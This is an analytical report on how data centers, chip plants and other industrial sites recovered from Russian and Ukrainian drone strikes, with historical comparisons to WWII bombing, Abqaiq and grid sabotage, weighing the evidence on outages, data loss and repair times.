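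The early strikes caused few lasting outages. One hit a BeMobile data center with room for up to 400 server cabinets. UCloud, a cloud company that rented space there, reported temporary failures. RTVI says most of the affected services soon moved to backup sites.

From September 23, many more people noticed the effects. A strike that day damaged a data center housing equipment for the internet provider UTELS, and around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. The next day, Russia destroyed a building housing the servers of the web hosting company MiroHost, which couldn't say when its services would return. By September 25, strikes had critically damaged at least six internet and hosting providers, according to Censor.NET's *Russia continues attacking data centres*.

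Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said about ten data centers in Kyiv were damaged in September, Первак reports in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*. "Damaged" could mean anything from some broken network equipment to a ruined building. No list has been published of how long each operator was down.

A strike on September 25 damaged a data center belonging to Datagroup, a telecommunications company, but Datagroup said that its customers' data was safe and that all its services were still running from backup sites. Cosmonova, which carried video for several broadcasters, also suffered damage that day, and a second strike then put its data center out of operation. According to RTVI, the attack destroyed the room that housed the data center, and Cosmonova said the site would not work again. The television channels Novyny.Live and Armiia TV suspended broadcasts,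 and the public broadcaster Suspilne lost the video players on its website.

Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents the internet exchange 1-IX, told the Kyiv Independent that companies can limit the harm by duplicating equipment, keeping spare routes and spreading equipment across several locations, including some abroad. Each measure requires paying for something that sits mostly idle in peacetime, and many Ukrainian providers have no backup site because of the cost.

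The two governments also disagree about the purpose of the strikes. Russia's defense ministry said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian army. It then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War considers the strikes part of a wider effort to hurt Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder. At least two of the data centers were in ordinary office buildings. Russian attacks on Kyiv killed and injured people throughout that week.

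Russia didn't come close to cutting off all of Ukraine. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at two American research institutes, said in Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) that Russia would have to strike a hundred different sites continuously to do that. Trach thought temporary outages were more likely than a nationwide one because Ukraine's network is decentralized. Both were judging a campaign only a few weeks old, and a long one could use up the backup sites that Datagroup and others relied on.

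### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine retaliated within weeks. Its main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine, a large cloud business and the language models behind the Alice assistant. Drones struck Yandex's data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night before October 8, the one in Kaluga the following night, and a third in Vladimir on October 11. Within four days, Yandex lost the use of all or part of three of its five data centers.

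The damage varied from site to site. The strike on Sasovo started a fire, and Yandex suspended work there. The company said several modules in Kaluga had stopped but didn't say which services they supported. The site in Vladimir stopped completely, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*.

These sites also served many other companies. The Insider reports that on October 8 users had trouble reaching Russian Railways, the classified-ads site Avito, the property site Cian and several news outlets. Later strikes disrupted banking and payments. Strikes on three sites in Russia therefore disrupted a wider range of national services than strikes on about ten in Kyiv, probably in part because the Russian sites were larger. Yandex originally planned room for more than 3,800 cabinets at Kaluga, over nine times as many as BeMobile's site in Kyiv could hold.

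Yandex's cloud customers also had trouble moving. The company told those in its Sasovo zone to shift their work to its other zones, but the outage limited their ability to create new virtual machines and databases, presumably because too many customers were trying to use the remaining capacity. Yandex kept its own services running by sharply reducing their features, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026).

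It isn't certain that Ukraine was aiming at the data center in Sasovo, because the building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory. If the drones were meant for the factory, the data center caught fire because it was close to an important target. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said after the strike that Ukraine always responds in kind, and within three days two more Yandex data centers came under attack in strikes that are hard to explain as accidents.

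### Did soot ruin the supercomputers?

The Sasovo site housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and the Vladimir site housed the third, Galushkin. Yandex uses them to train its AI models. All three run on A100 accelerators, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Western sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy modern accelerators, so losing these machines would have mattered far more to Yandex than to an American company.

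A week after the first strike, the Russian-language publication T-invariant reported that all three machines were out of service indefinitely. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reprints the article in English. The four computing specialists T-invariant interviewed were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity.

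The specialists argued that free cooling could draw soot and ash into the server room during a fire, even if the flames never reached it. Yandex says on its *energy efficiency* page that its data centers cool servers directly with outside air. Fans draw the air through filters and past the racks. Soot on a circuit board can cause short circuits and corrosion. How much reaches the servers depends partly on the condition of the filters.

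Liquid cooling would have offered some protection, because smoke can't get into a sealed pipe. Yandex said in the summer of 2026 that it was starting to add liquid cooling to its existing halls. The specialists doubted that it had finished everywhere.

T-invariant concluded that cleaning could take months and replacing damaged accelerators could take years. Some later reports left out this uncertainty. For example, UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) gives half a year as the upper limit for cleaning and states as fact that soot caused widespread short circuits.

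Yandex contradicted this on October 26, saying that the attacks hadn't harmed any of the three supercomputers and that it had removed them and was setting them up at new locations. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that Yandex gave no date for restarting them. According to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026), Russia's digital ministry had helped the company find extra space.

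Neither account is based on an independent inspection. The specialists inferred the damage from the cooling system and the fires, and the article gives no indication that they had examined the machines. Yandex could examine them, but it has reason to play down the damage, because it needs to reassure customers and investors and would find it embarrassing to admit that Ukraine had destroyed some of Russia's most powerful computers. Outsiders can't easily check the buildings on Yandex's maps, because the company blurs the satellite images of its cloud data centers.

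The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Small amounts of soot might have reached the servers, and Yandex might have cleaned them before it made its statement. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov contain 336 servers in total, which would take half a day to clean at the best rate OVHcloud's cleaners reached in Strasbourg. AI servers are more complicated, but even if each one took ten times as long, the job would take about five days. Half a year of cleaning is more believable for the whole Sasovo site, which can hold tens of thousands of servers, especially with a smaller crew.

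Corrosion or short circuits would be much worse than dirt. OVHcloud could fit new motherboards in its smoke-damaged servers, but Yandex couldn't replace burnt-out A100s so easily. However, Yandex would have had less reason to move all three machines and promise to train language models on them again if it had lost many A100s.

The supercomputers probably survived, at least mostly. A new benchmark run, or a new model that Yandex could show it had trained on them, would be better evidence than a press statement. Even by Yandex's account, the machines in Sasovo were idle for at least 18 days and the one in Vladimir for at least 15, with the installation still unfinished.

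The strikes may also have slowed AI training on servers that the drones did not hit. Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's Alice business, told Forbes in September that an automatic system switches servers to model training at night, when user traffic falls to about a tenth. With three sites down, Yandex had fewer spare servers for training.

### What Yandex restored and what it lost

Yandex said its key services were working again by October 23, 15 days after the first strike. But Yandex Disk, its online file store, was still recovering in late October, and some customers couldn't reach all their files, according to 360.ru's *«Яндекс» вывез три суперкомпьютера в новые места*.

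Yandex's cloud business also opened a new availability zone, which the company says took 13 days. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* notes that the company hasn't said where the zone is and that it offers fewer services than the older ones. Yandex set November 19 as the date for its cloud to return to normal terms. Right after the second strike, it had added a clause to its user agreement denying liability for outages caused by drones or shelling. AWS, by contrast, had stopped charging customers in the UAE.

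In November, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the remaining 2.84% was lost because the strikes had critically damaged the equipment and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. The company now switches on backups by default for new virtual machines, though customers can switch them off.

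The percentage may understate the loss at the sites the drones hit. Yandex describes it as a share of customer data in its cloud, which would include data in zones that weren't attacked. If the damaged sites held a third of the total, for instance, customers lost about 8.5% of the data stored there. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) instead describes it as a share of the data the strikes affected. Yandex hasn't said how many customers lost data or which sites held it.

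Even less is public about the buildings. Mediasat, citing the Russian technology site CNews, reported an estimate that rebuilding would take up to six months, including new equipment, if there were no more attacks. The estimate dates from mid-October, when Yandex was still assessing the damage. Yandex doesn't appear to have given a date for reopening any of the three sites. It removed the supercomputers, possibly because the buildings couldn't be repaired quickly, but possibly just to avoid another strike.

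### The strikes on Sber and VK

Ukraine's next target was a data center that Sber, Russia's largest bank, is building in the city of Balakovo at a cost of 30 billion rubles (about $360 million). Drones struck the site on October 14, when it held little or nothing. Sber confirmed the attack and said all its services were running normally, which is credible because it runs them from two other data centers. Photographs suggest that the strike damaged the building, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The attack on Balakovo also damaged homes and killed one person.

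The strike would delay computing power that Sber planned to add. Russian state media said in 2024 that the Balakovo site would house the country's largest supercomputer, with a start planned for 2027, according to Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. Sber hasn't said whether it still expects to finish on time. Striking an unfinished building doesn't reduce the computing power already installed, and it has a lasting effect only if the owner can't put the new machines elsewhere.

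On October 18, drones hit a data center near St. Petersburg owned by VK, the company behind Russia's largest social network. VK confirmed the attack and said its services were available as usual. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point claimed that the site held more than 20,000 servers and had suffered serious damage.

Outside measurements don't fully support either claim. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) reports that the tracking site Downdetector logged about 6,600 complaints in 24 hours. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that VK's network connectivity had fallen to 56% of its normal level. Neither figure measures how many users lost access, but together they make the "as usual" claim hard to accept. The network did stay partly usable, so VK must have been running much of it from other sites.

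Jauns.lv's *Datu centram "VKontakte" netālu no Sanktpēterburgas nodarīti kritiski postījumi* (2026) describes extensive roof damage to one building in a satellite image of the VK site, along with dark patches that look like traces of fire. The image came from a social media account, and it can't show how many servers inside still work. The article also details damage to racks, cooling and fire protection, but most of that is a guess from the outside.

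### Why some owners recovered and others didn't

| Case | Service recovery | Site recovery | Equipment | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bahrain | Most customers moved abroad before the region failed in April | Still down in mid-September; next update due in early 2027 | No figures | Whatever customers stored only there and hadn't moved |
| AWS, UAE | 37 services still disrupted after two months; many customers moved | Replacement under way in mid-September | No figures | Whatever customers stored only in one of three zones |
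| Datagroup, Kyiv | All services ran from backup sites | No date | Some damage | None reported |
| Cosmonova, Kyiv | Several broadcasters interrupted | Company said the site would not work again | Room destroyed | No figure |
| Yandex, three sites | Key services by October 23 | No reopening date | Supercomputers intact, by Yandex's account; other equipment critically damaged | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
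| Sber, Balakovo | No interruption reported | Still under construction | No figures | None reported |
| VK, near St. Petersburg | Normal, by VK's account; trackers recorded outages | No figure | Serious damage, by the attacker's account | None reported |

The time between strikes made a large difference to whether customers could move out. AWS's customers in Bahrain had weeks between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the second, and most left in that time. Yandex's customers had one night before the second strike and three before the third. Cosmonova had about a day. Even a good plan for moving everything out in a week could fail if the next drone arrived a day later.

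Owners also needed somewhere to move to. AWS could offer customers other regions far from the war. Datagroup had prepared its backup sites in advance. Yandex had two undamaged data centers, but they were already busy, so it had to reduce services and get extra space with the ministry's help.

A copy in another building would have saved the data lost in the peacetime fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon. In Bahrain, copies in two buildings could fail together, so customers needed one in a different region. Distance alone may not be enough, since drones reached all three of Yandex's sites, each in a different Russian region. The safest copy in a war is one the enemy can't reach or doesn't know about. An AI developer could easily keep several such copies of a model, so none of these campaigns would have erased a model that its developer wanted to keep.

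Computing power is harder to protect than data, because operators back up their data but don't keep a spare hall of accelerators. Yandex's supercomputers may have survived through luck in where the fires burned. If they did, Ukraine put them out of service for some weeks but didn't reduce the world's installed compute. No company in these three campaigns has confirmed the destruction of a large number of AI accelerators.

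### How Yandex's machines compare with an AI campus

Chervonenkis, the largest of the three supercomputers, has 199 servers with 1,592 accelerators, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. It draws 583 kilowatts (ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis*), about as much as five of Nvidia's recent 120-kilowatt cabinets. Lyapunov has 1,096 accelerators and draws 323 kilowatts, according to ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021). Galushkin scored between the other two on the standard speed test, so it probably has between 1,100 and 1,600 accelerators.

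The three machines have roughly 4,000 A100s in total. An A100 does about a third as many AI calculations per second as an H100, so this is equal to about 1,300 H100s. Even by Epoch AI's older count of the world's stock, destroying all three machines would have removed less than a hundredth of one percent of it. At the third-quarter 2026 rate, Google's chips alone would have replaced that much computing power in about an hour and a half.

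Losing the Chervonenkis supercomputer would have been serious for Russia, because it can't easily buy replacement accelerators. Chervonenkis ranked 19th on the Top500 list of the most powerful computers in November 2021. It had fallen to 101st by June 2026 but was still the most powerful computer Russia had publicly disclosed. How long a country needs to replace lost accelerators depends on both how many are made and whether anyone will sell to it.

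The buildings were larger than the supercomputers but much smaller than the biggest AI sites. Yandex planned 63 megawatts for Kaluga, its largest data center, while the largest AI site in operation has about 1,037. A strike that stopped several modules in Kaluga might stop a similar number of halls on an AI campus and leave most of it intact. But those halls would hold newer, denser equipment, so the owner could lose far more computing power in the same floor area.

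Soot might be less of a problem on an AI campus, because liquid carries most of the heat away from the chips, and chillers replace the stream of outside air. Fans still cool other parts of many servers, so smoke inside the building could do damage. A strike that broke the coolant pipes could stop the chips within seconds.

The machines on a gigawatt campus would also be much harder to move. Yandex could drive the 336 servers in Chervonenkis and Lyapunov to another building with about a megawatt to spare. A gigawatt campus contains thousands of liquid-cooled cabinets. Its owner might be able to move those from one or two damaged halls to a site with the right cooling and enough power, but moving all of them would require finding a gigawatt somewhere else.

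## Air strikes on chip plants and other industry

Since 2023, Ukraine has hit at least five Russian plants that make chips or other semiconductor devices. The best documented is Kremniy El in Bryansk, which stopped production after strikes in October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. It resumed production within about three months of the October 2024 strike, but no reliable public evidence shows that it had recovered from the March 2026 strike by late 2026.

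These plants make much older kinds of chips than AI accelerators, and no one has yet bombed a plant with EUV scanners. Other industries have a longer history of being attacked, especially ball bearings and synthetic oil in Germany during World War II, and oil and electricity in recent wars. Those attacks help explain why some damage lasts for days and some for years.

### Kremniy El

Kremniy El is Russia's second-largest maker of microelectronics for the military. The Moscow Times (2023) cites local media as saying that 94% of the company's output went to the defense ministry. Drones reportedly attacked the plant in August and September 2023, though the newspaper couldn't immediately verify the September reports.

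The first reported stoppage followed a drone attack on a defense microelectronics plant in Bryansk on the night of October 19, 2024. In Ukrinform's *Defense microelectronics plant in Bryansk halts production following drone attack*, the director, Oleg Dantsev, says the plant was having trouble buying spare parts for its production equipment and power supply.

Drones struck again on January 24, 2025. According to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025), the plant said the attack had damaged production facilities and a warehouse, and disrupted its power supply and assembly lines. It halted production, so it must have been making at least some chips before the strike, which means the October stoppage lasted less than 14 weeks despite the shortage of parts. The plant doesn't appear to have said when it recovered from the January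 strike.

A heavier attack on March 10, 2026 killed at least six people in the city and injured 42. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, Ukraine's General Staff estimated that fire had covered about 1,000 square meters of the main production building and 400 square meters of a warehouse, and that production would stop for about six months. OSW's *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026) noted a week after the strike that no published satellite images had confirmed the damage. Later images showed hits on the main building.

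Six months is believable. Renesas needed 97 days to recover from a smaller fire at Naka, even with a lot of outside help. Because of Western sanctions, Kremniy El had far fewer companies willing to help.

Some analysts expected the plant to be out for years. Tsybulska (2026), in *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, argues that Russia can neither buy nor make replacements for the lost tools, some of which came from Soviet manufacturers that no longer exist. This is an opinion piece by the head of a Ukrainian campaign group, and it overstates the case. It says the strike also destroyed equipment from Planar, but Planar is in Belarus, Russia's closest ally, and has no reason to refuse an order. In 2025, a company in Zelenograd announced a lithography machine, developed with Planar, that prints 350-nanometer patterns, which are finer and harder to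 make than the 500-nanometer patterns Kremniy El regularly produced. Russia could probably replace many of the tools, but slowly.

In April, the partisan group ATESH said its agents had found production still halted and the plant in "emergency recovery mode". Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* focused on the stoppage and UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk, Russians are urgently resuming* (2026) on the repairs, but both rely on the same claim from a group that is fighting Russia.

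Ukraine struck the plant again on July 7. The General Staff was still assessing the damage when the news site Holovne v Ukraini reported the attack. Ukraine may have believed the plant was close to restarting, or may just have wanted to disrupt the repairs. The General Staff's original six-month estimate would have ended in September, but the July strike could have delayed a restart well beyond that.

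### Zelenograd and the other Russian plants

Mikron and Angstrem are both in Zelenograd, a center of the Russian electronics industry near Moscow. A drone hit a Mikron building on May 28, 2025, damaging the roof and part of the structure but injuring no one, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Hit Russia's Largest Microelectronics Production Facility* (2025). Mikron doesn't appear to have reported a stoppage. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that revenue at Mikron's parent group, Element, was only 2% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This is weak evidence about Mikron because Element owns many other companies, but a long stoppage at such a large plant would probably have reduced the group's revenue more.

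Ukrainian drones hit Angstrem on May 17, 2026, in a large attack on the Moscow region that killed three people. Satellite images showed roof damage and signs of fire at its main workshop, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Damage Main Workshop of Russian Angstrom Microelectronics Manufacturer*. A second production building, designed for larger wafers and more than twice as many of them, seems to have escaped damage. It could not simply take over the work, because its operator was still trying to restart production there.

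Angstrem's accounts will be a poor guide to how much the strike hurt it. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026) reports that the company was already in bankruptcy proceedings, with debts of 236 billion rubles (about $3.2 billion) and a rescue plan that involves closing unprofitable lines. If Angstrem makes fewer chips in 2026, its financial troubles may be as much a cause as the drone strike. In September, an industry expert interviewed by Kommersant still named Angstrem among Russia's existing makers of power electronics, though she was describing the industry in general, not the state of the workshop.

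Ukraine has also hit lesser-known plants. In May 2025 it claimed to have struck a semiconductor plant in Bolkhov and started a fire there (Evertiq's *Ukrainian drone strike targets Russian semiconductor plant* (2025)). In June 2026, the regional governor confirmed significant damage to a production site in Voronezh, which The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh* (2026) identified as the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant. Euromaidan Press' *The Voronezh factory feeds the Pantsir, the Iskander-K, and the Kh-101* (2026) identifies it as VZPP-S, but the Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA identifies it as VZPP-Mikron. The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that a strike hit Proton, an optoelectronics maker in Oryol, on October 23.

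| Plant | Strike | Reported damage | Stoppage | Evidence of later production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremniy El | October 2024 | Fire; production equipment and power supply | Less than 14 weeks | Halted a second time in January 2025 |
| Kremniy El | January 2025 | Production facilities, warehouse, power supply | Length unpublished | Working before March 2026, by Ukrainian accounts |
| Kremniy El | March 2026 | Main production building and warehouse | About six months, by Ukraine's estimate | None reliable; struck again in July |
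| Mikron | May 2025 | Roof and part of a building | None reported | Parent group's revenue nearly steady |
| Angstrem | May 2026 | Main workshop | No figure | Expert still listed it as a producer in September |
| Voronezh plant | June 2026 | "Significant", by the governor's account | No figure | No figure |

Russia's most advanced mass-produced chips come from Mikron and have 90-nanometer features, a level TSMC reached in 2004. TSMC now mass-produces 2-nanometer chips, and although the names of recent generations no longer correspond closely to any measurement on the chip, the gap is still very large. Coarser patterns tolerate more dust and vibration, so an old plant can restart in conditions that would ruin the wafers in a new one.

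The Russian plants are also small. Angstrem's damaged workshop could process about 80,000 wafers a year, none wider than 150 millimeters. A modern plant that starts 1,000 wafers a day, each 300 millimeters wide, would process as much silicon in 20 days as the workshop could in a year. Destroying all the Russian plants would hurt the Russian military but have almost no effect on the world's supply of AI accelerators.

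### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Information about the German war economy is much better, because the Allies captured the factories' records. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined those records, questioned the people who had run German industry, and published its summary report on the European war in September 1945.

In 1943, plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Nearly every vehicle, aircraft and gun needed them, so American planners expected their loss to slow all German arms production. Bombers first attacked on August 17. According to the Survey, Schweinfurt's September output was 35% of its level before the raid.

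A second raid on October 14 again caused severe damage, but German defenses shot down 62 of the 228 bombers. The Americans couldn't sustain such losses and didn't return to Schweinfurt for four months. Germany put one official in charge of recovery, with first claim on workers and materials, and spread production across more sites. Factories drew on large stocks of bearings, and manufacturers redesigned equipment to use other types.

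The machines inside the factories had survived much better than the buildings. The Survey found that this was common in such raids. A lathe or grinding machine is a heavy piece of metal, and workers could often dig it out of the rubble, clean it and set it up in another building.

Bearing production had returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944, about a year after the October raid, despite further attacks. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production. Stocks and substitutes protected the bearing industry's customers during its long recovery.

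Albert Speer, who ran German arms production, wrote after the war that a rapid series of attacks on all the bearing plants would have brought arms production to a standstill within about four months. No such campaign took place, so his estimate was never tested, and he may have underestimated how much further his engineers could have reduced the need for bearings.

### The synthetic-oil campaign

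Germany had little crude oil of its own and made much of its fuel from coal in large synthetic-oil plants. The main bombing campaign against these plants began on May 12, 1944, and had hit every major one by July. According to the Survey, their production fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, a drop of about 95%. Their output of aviation gasoline fell by an even larger percentage, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

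Repairs were fast here too. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairing the oil plants, dispersing them and building new ones underground. The difference from Schweinfurt was that the bombers kept coming back. The Survey traced this in detail at Leuna, the largest synthetic-oil plant:

| Attack in 1944 | When production restarted | Output reached before the next stoppage |
|---|---|---|
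| May 12 | After about 10 days | Partial |
| May 28 | June 3 | 75% of capacity |
| July 7 | After 2 days | 53% |
| July 20 | After 3 days | 35% |
| July 28 and 29, then five more by October 7 | October 14 | Interrupted again on November 2, then 28% by November 20 |

Leuna's crews could restart the plant within days, but after each attack in July its production peaked at a lower level than before. The plant endured 22 attacks, and its production averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Production on a single day could have suggested that the bombing was failing, as on July 19, when the plant was running at 53%.

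Dispersal didn't save Germany's oil industry. A synthetic-oil plant was a huge connected system of pipes and pressure vessels, so Germany couldn't break it up and move it into sheds as it had with bearing machines. The war ended before the underground oil plants were complete.

### Abqaiq

On September 14, 2019, an air attack hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing complex at Abqaiq and its oil field at Khurais. The kingdom lost 5.7 million barrels a day of production, about half its output and about 5% of the world's supply. Three days later, the energy minister said that half of the lost production was already back. The state oil company, Aramco, returned production to its earlier level in 11 days.

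Some of the repairs took longer than that. Aramco could restore output before it had fixed everything because Saudi Arabia normally produces less oil than it can. Aramco also supplied customers from storage, moved production to other fields, brought in thousands of workers and looked for parts around the world. Nobody attacked the complex again during the repairs, so Abqaiq shows how quickly a rich company can recover from one night of damage, but not how it would cope with repeated attacks.

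### Russian refineries

Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil refineries has lasted much longer. Reuters calculated that strikes at times shut as much as a fifth of Russia's refining capacity between August and October 2025, but that the amount of oil refined fell by only a few percent. Russia had more refineries than it needed, so it could use idle capacity while crews repaired the damage. Some regions still had gasoline shortages, and Russia restricted exports.

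The attacks continued through 2026. On July 12, drones damaged both primary refining units at Syzran, according to Censor.NET's *Key units at Syzran Oil Refinery have been damaged*. On October 8, another attack damaged two units at Salavat that together can process about 10 million tons of crude a year. Satellite images later showed what appeared to be repair cranes there, Censor.NET reports in *Drone attack damaged facilities at the Salavat oil refinery* (2026). The Novoshakhtinsk refinery came under attack repeatedly during the year and suffered extensive damage on November 23, according to UA.News' *A satellite captured extensive damage at the Novoshakhtinsk Oil Refinery* (2026).

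The images are good evidence of damage, but they don't reliably show how much fuel production Russia lost, because a refinery with a burnt unit may partly restart in a week and another refinery may make up the rest. However, each refinery that Ukraine damages leaves Russia with less idle capacity, so the kind of strike that made little difference in 2025 could cause a shortage later.

### Ukraine's power grid

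Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022. Millions of people lost power that winter, and on November 23 most of the country had no electricity. But crews repaired the network quickly, and by April 2023 Ukraine had enough power to resume exports.

The recovery didn't last. Russia attacked power stations heavily from March 2024. That September, the International Energy Agency estimated that Ukraine had lost more than two thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. It warned that the country could fall up to 6 gigawatts short in the coming winter, almost a third of expected peak demand.

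Ukraine got replacement equipment from abroad, some of it secondhand. Lithuania dismantled a disused power station in Vilnius and sent the parts to Ukraine. Russia kept attacking sites that Ukraine had repaired. OSW reports that a strike on March 14, 2026 again hit a power station and a large substation that supply the Kyiv area, and damaged 184 facilities in total. Ukraine said it had stopped more than nine in ten of the drones and missiles used that night.

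### Repetition and repair time

Whether damage lasts depends partly on how often attacks come relative to how long repairs take. Suppose a strike stops a factory completely and its output then recovers at a steady rate over 60 days. With one strike a year, the factory would lose 30 days of production, or about 8% of its annual output. A strike every 60 days would halve its output, and a strike every 20 days would cut it to a sixth of normal. If recovery took a year, a single strike would halve the first year's output.

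Leuna recovered quickly, so its attackers had to keep bombing it. A leading chip plant would recover much more slowly if it lost tools such as EUV scanners, which take more than a year to replace. One successful attack that destroyed them could cause as much delay as a long campaign against an oil plant. A chip plant that kept its tools but lost power or clean air might recover in weeks, so an attacker would have to strike repeatedly to keep it closed.

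Repeated stops would also hurt a chip plant more than a refinery. A refinery that runs for two weeks between attacks produces two weeks of fuel. If each stop spoiled most of a chip plant's work in progress, the plant could run for half the year and have very little to sell.

### Can the machines be saved or replaced?

As Schweinfurt showed, pictures of a ruined building can be a poor guide to lost production. A more recent example is the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, where a Ukrainian strike damaged a workshop in February 2026. By November, Russia had demolished the workshop and cleared the site, according to Defence24's *A Russian factory producing Iskander missiles has disappeared* (2026). No one outside Russia seems to know whether the factory now makes fewer missiles. It might have moved the machines before the demolition, or lost them.

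Chip tools would probably fare worse than German lathes. Dust, soot or water could disable a tool that hadn't been hit, and a roof collapse would bring all three. The tools also wouldn't work in an ordinary shed, so the owner can't disperse the plant around the countryside after the first raid. In this respect, a chip plant is much more like a synthetic-oil plant than a bearing factory.

Spare parts would be easier to get in some ways than they were for Kremniy El. ASML and the other large toolmakers refuse to supply Russia, but they would want to help TSMC or Samsung, and their own factories might be far from the fighting. The problem would be their limited production capacity. Money and political support got Aramco its parts quickly, but even TSMC would have to wait for any scanners that hadn't been built yet.

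### Spare capacity elsewhere

In several of these cases, stocks or spare capacity made up for much of the damage. Saudi Arabia had oil in storage, Russia had idle refineries, and German factories had stocks of bearings. Tsybulska expects Mikron to take over some but not all of Kremniy El's orders, because the two plants specialize in different products. Russia also has stockpiles and smuggled foreign chips, so the loss would affect its weapons factories gradually.

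Makers of leading chips have much less spare capacity. Tsybulska notes that customers had already bought all of TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity for 2026. If one of TSMC's plants stopped, the others couldn't increase production much. AI developers would still have the chips they had already installed, which would give them some of the protection that stocks of bearings gave German industry.

### Air defense

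Because there are few leading chip plants, an attacker has few sites to hit, but a defender can also concentrate its air defenses around them. Ukraine has too many substations to protect each one this well, and Russia has a similar problem with its refineries.

The defenses around Schweinfurt helped save the bearing industry more than repairs did, because they kept bombers away for four months. But Leuna had the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe and was still idle for most of the last year of the war. The loss of aviation gasoline also grounded German fighters and shortened pilot training, which made later raids easier. Tsybulska argues that strikes on chip plants could likewise make later raids on Russia easier, since fewer chips would mean fewer air-defense missiles.

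Moscow's air defenses are among the strongest in Russia, but they have not stopped every attack. According to OSW, Ukraine launched mass drone attacks on the capital in mid-March 2026 without hitting anything in or near it. Two months later, drones got through to Angstrem. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s ‘Silicon Valley’ Targeted in Major Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) describes a night a year earlier when a drone hit Mikron and Russia said it had shot down nearly 300 drones across the country.

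An air defense that stops nine attacks in ten may be good enough for a refinery if crews can repair the damage from the tenth within a month, though it might not be for a plant full of EUV scanners. Drone hits on Mikron and Kremniy El in 2024 and 2025 caused fairly limited damage, and a leading plant might also suffer only a burnt roof and some scrapped wafers. But if one attack destroyed most of its scanners, the plant could lose more than a year of production.

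## Sabotage on the ground and through software

In publicly known cases, saboteurs have done much less damage to data centers and chip plants than air strikes have. The most serious sabotage hit other targets. Gunfire disabled a California substation for 27 days in 2013, arson left part of Berlin without power for up to five days in 2026, and a computer worm wrecked about 1,000 machines at an Iranian uranium plant. The best-known case at a chip company is an untargeted virus that disrupted TSMC's plants for about three days in 2018.

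### Attacks on the power grid

On April 16, 2013, attackers shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. They damaged 17 large transformers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Power substation attack exposes potential flaws in U.S. infrastructure security* (2014). Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and asking people to use less. The Wall Street Journal later reported that repairs took 27 days. Replacing the transformers would have taken far longer.

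In response to the Metcalf attack, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the American grid, to produce one on physical security in March 2014. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the resulting standard, CIP-014, that November. The standard requires owners of the most critical substations to assess the threats to those sites and write a security plan. Commissioner John Norris warned against overreacting to Metcalf and wanted cyberattacks and natural disasters to get as much attention, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks*.

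Others thought the rule was too weak. FERC (2020) summarizes a complaint that CIP-014 doesn't require the plans to be effective or a regulator to approve them. In *Loopholes in Grid Physical Security Identified*, the advocacy group Secure the Grid counted 245 physical attacks in utilities' reports to the government from October 2015 through the end of 2019, an average of more than one a week. CIP-014 had not changed much by early 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *Registered Entities Expect a Significant Increase in NERC's Focus on Physical Security* (2023), although FERC had sent NERC new instructions after further attacks in 2022.

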